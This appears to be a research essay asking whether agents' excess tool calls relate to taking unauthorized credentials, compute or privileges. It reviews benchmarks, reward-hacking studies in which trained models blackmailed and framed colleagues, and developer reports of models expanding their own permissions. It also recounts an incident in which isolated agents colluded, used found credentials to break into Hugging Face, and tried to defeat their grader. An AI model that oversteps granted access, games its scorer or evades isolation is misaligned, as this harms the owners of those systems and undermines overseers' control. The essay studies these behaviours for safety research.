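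Results on one of these sets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, suggest that the usual labels miss many wasted searches. Training cut the 7B model's searches per question from 3.86 to 1.18. Only about 4% of its original searches counted as redundant, and before training it could answer only a quarter of the questions from memory. Most of the searches that training eliminated were therefore neither redundant nor unnecessary by the paper's definitions. Yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, so many of them must have added little, perhaps because they were badly worded or returned nothing relevant.

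In *CARE-PO*, a training penalty on calls even accompanied better results on GAIA, a set of long research tasks. The 27B model's calls per task fell from 10.7 to 5.2, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. For the 9B model, more than half of the reduction came from attempts that had previously reached the limit of 20 calls, nearly all of which had ended in a wrong answer. Repeating a failed query until the limit is hard to describe as gathering information. But the same training cut the 9B model's calls too far on easier questions that needed about two steps. At the setting that favored fewer calls, its success rate on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 75.8% to 63.2%.

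### What a trained price can't separate

These experiments support the claim that many useless calls persist because training doesn't penalize them. They provide much less evidence about why a model makes a particular call, because several explanations predict that a penalty in training will reduce calls. If the model searches out of habit, training can weaken the habit it had strengthened. If the model searches because it expects a better answer, it can learn that some searches are no longer worthwhile. A preference for information itself could also fade if acting on it lowered the reward.

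Selective cuts don't settle the question either, since training might simply have taught the model to call tools on problems that look hard.

The collapses are evidence against these models having a strong drive for information that training can't easily remove. A few hundred training steps were enough to make a model almost stop calling tools, even where calls would have earned it more reward. But this doesn't show whether the model was pursuing information as a means to an end before this training.

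A better test would change the penalty on calls without any further training. *CARE-PO* comes close, since it uses a tag in the prompt to set whether the model should favor fewer calls or a higher success rate. The trained 9B model averaged 3.42 calls with one tag and 4.44 with the other. But it had trained with both tags, so it could have learned a separate habit for each.

The same tags had less effect on the model before training. The tag for fewer calls cut its average from 8.26 to 7.01 and lowered its success rate by 3.2 points. Giving the untrained model an explicit budget of calls raised its average slightly, to 8.50, and lowered its success rate by 4.8 points. The models that Wu and colleagues tested with a stated price also chose their searches badly. All these models responded to a new price or limit, but not as a careful planner would.

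Testing a model at a price it was not trained on is more informative. *ToolOrchestra* (2025), which trains a model to balance correctness, efficiency and user preferences when it coordinates tools, is one possible starting point for such a test. In the simpler example with two candidate answers, at most two searches are worthwhile at a price of 0.02. An experimenter could train a model at that price, then state a different price and count how many times the model searches when its searches find nothing.

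| Stated price | Weighs each search | Keeps its trained habit | Searches less when any price is mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 2 | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 2 | Fewer than 2 |

The lower price is the most informative of the three. If a model makes an extra search when the price falls, and only where real doubt remains, it is responding to the value of the search. A model that searches less when the price rises may only be following a hint to be frugal.

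## Whether the tendency spreads to permissions, compute and credentials

A penalty on searches can cut a model's searching by half or more. If over-searching is part of a wider tendency to acquire useful things, the same training should also make the model less likely to use a colleague's access token or take computing time that nobody assigned to it. There were three reasons to expect such a link: access helps a model get information, training may teach a model to get past any obstacle, and an agent that can infer why information is useful may infer that compute is useful too.

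The closest studies offer only indirect evidence on this question. Some train models to search more or less but don't measure what the models do when they reach a locked file. Others measure how agents treat permissions without varying how much the agents learned to search. A study that does both may exist.

### What a direct test would look like

Tang and colleagues have already done part of the experiment by training copies of a 7B model with and without a penalty for unneeded searches. The copies differed much more in how often they searched than in accuracy. An experimenter could give both copies the same office tasks and count how often each used access that nobody had granted.

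A difference between these two copies would still be hard to interpret, because the penalty might have taught the model to do less of everything. It would then leave the token alone for reasons unrelated to searching. Reinforcement learning of any kind might also change how a model treats limits. A better experiment would train five copies on the same questions.

| Copy | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
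| Heavy searcher | Outcome-only reward, with a search engine | Learns to over-search |
| Light searcher | The same, with a penalty on unneeded searches | Main comparison |
| No search | Outcome-only reward, with the right passages supplied | Shows what reinforcement learning does by itself |
| Short thinker | Free searches, with a penalty on long reasoning | Shows whether any penalty teaches general restraint |
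| Obstacle course | As the heavy searcher, but searches often fail several times before one works | Shows whether practice at getting past failures matters |

Training runs with identical settings can turn out differently, so each copy needs several runs. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used four or five runs per condition to study how learned cheating spreads.

For the outcome, the experimenter could use ToolPrivBench, a benchmark from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three of them carry far more authority than it requires. The experimenter would also need tasks with access that the agent is not allowed to use, like those in *Instrumental Choices*. The measures would be:

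- how often the model uses a forbidden credential or an overpowered tool, for each opportunity it meets
- whether it asks for access or reports that something is missing
- whether it takes more than the task needs, or keeps the access afterwards
- whether it completes the task, since a model that gives up early also breaks fewer rules

Half the tasks would include the locked information in the request, to test whether models bypass locks to get information or out of a learned habit of getting past obstacles. Half would also state the rule explicitly. If heavy and light searchers differed only when the rule was not explicit, weak attention to limits would be a good explanation for the difference.

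The experiment would have to be large, because agents rarely take unauthorized access. The experimenter needs about 430 runs of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in how often a copy does this, and about 1,140 runs of each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%.

### Shortcuts when the official route fails

*Instrumental Choices* comes closest to measuring agents' tendency to seek resources. It places agents in seven small simulated workplaces, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that breaks policy. In one, a team's cloud budget is running out, and the agent can request an extension or move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline, and can use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. The prompt never mentions the shortcut.

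Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight variants. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The paper gives most comparisons as percentage-point differences, which imply these counts.

| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
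| Critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The models almost never took a permitted shortcut that gained them nothing. As in a devaluation test, this suggests that they took shortcuts because they were useful, not out of habit. But they also left a useful, permitted shortcut alone in 92% of runs. They had little need of it, since they could nearly always finish through the official route. An agent that saw spare credits or privileges as useful for later would have had a reason to take them anyway. So these results count against the idea that models collect resources for general use, at least on short tasks like these.

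Blocking the official route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. The researchers audited the transcripts and confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official route first. In one blocked budget task, GLM-5.1 cut the team's usage safely, found it was still 500 credits short, and moved 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 left the same task unfinished and reported the shortfall.

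GLM-5.1's transfer fits the argument that access is a means to an end, since the model took exactly what was missing. But it also fits a model that has learned to get past obstacles. To distinguish these explanations, the benchmark would need a variant in which the official route is blocked and the shortcut is useless too. An agent that had learned only to get past obstacles might still take the shortcut.

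Weak attention to limits explains some of this behavior, but the agents had usually seen the limit. In 69 of the 83 cases, the agent opened the policy or another document that stated the limit before taking the shortcut, though the audit didn't test whether it had understood the policy. In a follow-up on blocked tasks, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. The last result resembles what happens with unanswerable questions, where a model keeps searching partly because its training never gave it an acceptable way to stop.

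Shortcuts were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. The other four tasks, including the one with the privileged account, produced 13 cases in 960 runs.

Two of these models also appeared in *Diagram-MMU*, the scientific diagram benchmark, where Claude Opus 4.6 used tools far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro. If frequent tool calls and unauthorized shortcuts came from one tendency, Claude should have taken more shortcuts than Gemini, but it did not. The comparison therefore does not support a link, although two models are very weak evidence and most of Claude's calls seem to have been useful.

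### Choosing more authority than a task needs

Unlike *Instrumental Choices*, ToolPrivBench allows the agent to use every tool it is given, and measures whether it picks a needlessly powerful one. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call works. Yang and colleagues count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before it has tried all three ordinary ones.

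Six of the eleven models tested did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9% and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made it more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool on its first call in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed, and in another 35 after two had failed.

A habit of searching would not obviously produce this pattern. Training like that of *Search-R1* rewards a model for retrying the same tool, and a model that did so in ToolPrivBench would always succeed without extra authority. Switching to a more powerful tool fits the broader lesson of getting past any obstacle, but the model could also have reasonably guessed that the ordinary tools were all down.

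Only two of the eleven models most often chose tools that exposed more data than the task needed. Most of the others more often chose tools that used administrator authority, skipped safety checks or left lasting access. This suggests that the agents were not mainly seeking information, but the comparison is rough because the scenarios differ in other ways.

Three of the eleven models also appear in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. Of these, GPT-5.2 made the fewest tool calls on easy math questions and had the lowest rate of over-privileged choices, at 9.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the most calls, but its rate of about 32% was lower than Qwen3-8B's 64.9%. The two measures therefore don't rise together consistently across the three models, and even a perfect match would not show whether one behavior led to the other.

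Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested weak attention to limits more directly. They ran eight models on the same scenarios and added labels to the tool descriptions stating each tool's type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, which was about half the original rate for the model with that reduction. Labels in the same format that gave only a typical response time had no such effect. So part of the problem is that models overlook a tool's privileges unless something points them out.

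On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until every ordinary tool had failed once. Parkinson and colleagues got better results by combining the labels with an instruction to use the least authority necessary. In the best case, the share of scenarios that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the same instruction, they also told models to retry a failed tool or try others at the same level. That is how to succeed in this benchmark, so the gain may not come entirely from a stronger tendency to stay within limits.

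*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of this behavior, describes a different kind of inattention, in which some models treat an ordinary tool's lack of an optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool that has it. The task never required that feature, so using the more powerful tool is a little like looking up which county McComb is in. This may be the closest parallel to over-searching in the research on privileges.

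### What models write about instrumental goals

Reinforcement learning might also make models reason more about instrumental goals in general, which would support the argument that they will come to reason about compute as they do about information. He et al. (2025) studied this question with a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people, but no category is about gathering information.

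Alparslan and colleagues ran the benchmark on successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that passed a program's check, as training for search agents usually does. A judge model marked responses that showed instrumental reasoning.

| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
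|---|---|
| After learning from worked examples | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is also doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses from that step. The fall by the end is better supported, and the rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

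The fall may be smaller than it looks. The table counts responses that scored at least 0.5 out of 1, and the 7B model's average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which a reasoning model can use up before it reaches an answer, so some later responses may have scored low because they were incomplete. Even so, if rewarding right answers had taught this model to value power in general, the rate should have ended higher than it started. The benchmark scores written answers, so it can't show what the model would do with a real credential, and it hardly tests whether the model pays too little attention to limits.

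### Whether learned cheating spreads

The best evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can change behavior elsewhere comes from studies of reward hacking. According to Jose and Stastny, MacDiarmid and others (2025) trained models on coding tasks that allowed the models to cheat, and the models then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other settings. Taylor and others (2025) found a similar spread in models trained on demonstrations of cheating.

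Jose and Stastny repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors, so the model had to cheat to pass, and the prompt hinted at the available cheats. They then tested the model in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop its employer from installing a monitoring system. In another, it was a trading assistant that could frame a colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's trading program. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall. The misconduct therefore extended to situations where a model could escape oversight or gain influence, although none of the main tests measured the use of credentials or compute.

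The experiment had the kind of control group that a search experiment needs. Copies trained on a version of the problems where the cheats didn't work showed no such change, and neither did runs where the model could cheat but never learned to. The change therefore came from learning to cheat rather than from reinforcement learning on code.

Over-searching differs from cheating because the instructions usually allow it. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but afterwards it scored about the same as models that had never learned to. Tan and colleagues had seen this effect in models that learned by copying examples, and Jose and Stastny found it under the method used to train search agents. Their result strengthens the analogy with search agents whose instructions permit unlimited searches. The effect isn't fully reliable, since Golechha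 and others (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

The permission also had to be in the prompt. In another condition, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find faults. The model described cheating favorably afterward, even when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that weren't trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing connection between cheating and misconduct. Models presumably don't connect searching with misconduct, which is another reason to expect less spread.

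The argument about obstacles fits these results best of the three, since training rewarded the models for getting past a test by improper means. But framing a colleague doesn't remove an obstacle to writing code, so the training seems to have changed the models more broadly than that argument implies. The argument about overlooking limits explains blackmail even less well. The studies show that the effects of narrow training can spread when the trained behavior is misconduct, but an extra search isn't misconduct.

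### What developers report

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which reports how the model behaved in testing, describes earlier versions that searched for credentials and tried to expand their own permissions. In several cases they reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The card also reports clear attempts to cover something up in less than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, but that figure doesn't measure how often the model looked for credentials.

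For a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and says they were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any independent goal. At that rate, there could still be almost 100 such responses in every million. An outside tester also saw the model get around its restrictions and read files outside its intended environment, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. This case is the closest of these to a locked spreadsheet, because the model gained access to information.

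The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* also interprets the unauthorized actions of the early Mythos versions as attempts to do what users had asked. That fits the argument that access is a means to an end. It gives less support to the idea that these models gather resources for general use, though a company's monitoring might not recognize an action meant to help with a later task.

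Inattention explains these cases less well than it explains the ToolPrivBench results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, and that evidence from the model's internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. If Anthropic is right, the model acted despite having registered the limit. As with the probes for tool need, though, information inside a model doesn't necessarily influence what it does.

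METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leads to a similar conclusion. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scored each case for deception and for overreach, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines to include acquiring or using resources the agent wasn't meant to have. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. An agent that conceals what it did presumably recognizes that it shouldn't have done it. METR chose the cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show how common such behavior is.

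None of these figures can be compared with a model's rate of unneeded searches, because they count actions per response or per transcript, and in most responses the model never meets a restriction. Developers could make the figures much more informative by reporting how often a model met a restriction and in what share of those cases it bypassed the restriction.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

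In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of information. The test was ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proved it had succeeded. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to reconstruct what they did.

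Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed the scorer, the program that graded them, would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they wanted to know how it worked. One agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another model's attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether any other agent had credentials for the site. Another found some that worked. The agents later reached private database records and private code repositories.

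METR had AI systems label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
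| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis classed understanding or reaching the scorer as the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and finding solutions or other records for about 30. This is the clearest real case of agents seeking access as a means to information, since they looked for credentials to read restricted material.

The information was probably useless to the agents. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to defeat, so the flags they already had would have passed. The agents misjudged what they needed to know, as a model does when it searches for a fact it could have recalled. Many also had no clear account of how the attack would help, and joined in the hope of finding something interesting.

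Some of the behavior seems to go beyond gathering information. Two thirds of the labelled agents wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents used a cloud computing environment that belonged to someone else, and by 13 July they had administrator credentials for a system that OpenAI uses to distribute software. METR doesn't know whether they ever used those credentials. One agent wrote that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. We would expect an agent to take access it had no immediate use for if it had reasoned from the usefulness of information to the usefulness of resources, and this behavior is the strongest evidence here for that argument. But the evidence depends on the unchecked labels, and the agents were working for hundreds of others, which gave spare resources an unusually wide range of uses.

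The impossible tasks make the argument about obstacles plausible too. Like a model with an unanswerable question, an agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly, however long it worked. The incident doesn't show whether training had taught the agents to treat a company's security like a failed query. They did respond to results to some extent. A coordinating agent pursued the possibility that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its target software, and seemed to drop it when other agents found no connection. But its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

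The agents often noticed the limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few limits did hold. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. An explanation would have to show why the agents that went ahead cared so little about these limits when they still cared about others. Saying that they gave the limits too little weight comes close to restating what they did.

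The number of agents that took part is a poor guide to how an agent would behave alone. The 700 participants were at most a few percent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. But of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack grew, more than 90% joined. Whether an agent joined seems to have depended heavily on whether it had found the others.

The incident shows that wanting information can lead agents to take credentials. Nobody has reported whether these agents also made unneeded calls on easy questions, so the incident doesn't show that over-searching leads to taking credentials. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular reinforcement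 learning runs. A developer that kept copies of a model from throughout those runs could test each one for unneeded searches and unauthorized access, and see whether the two rose together or one came first.
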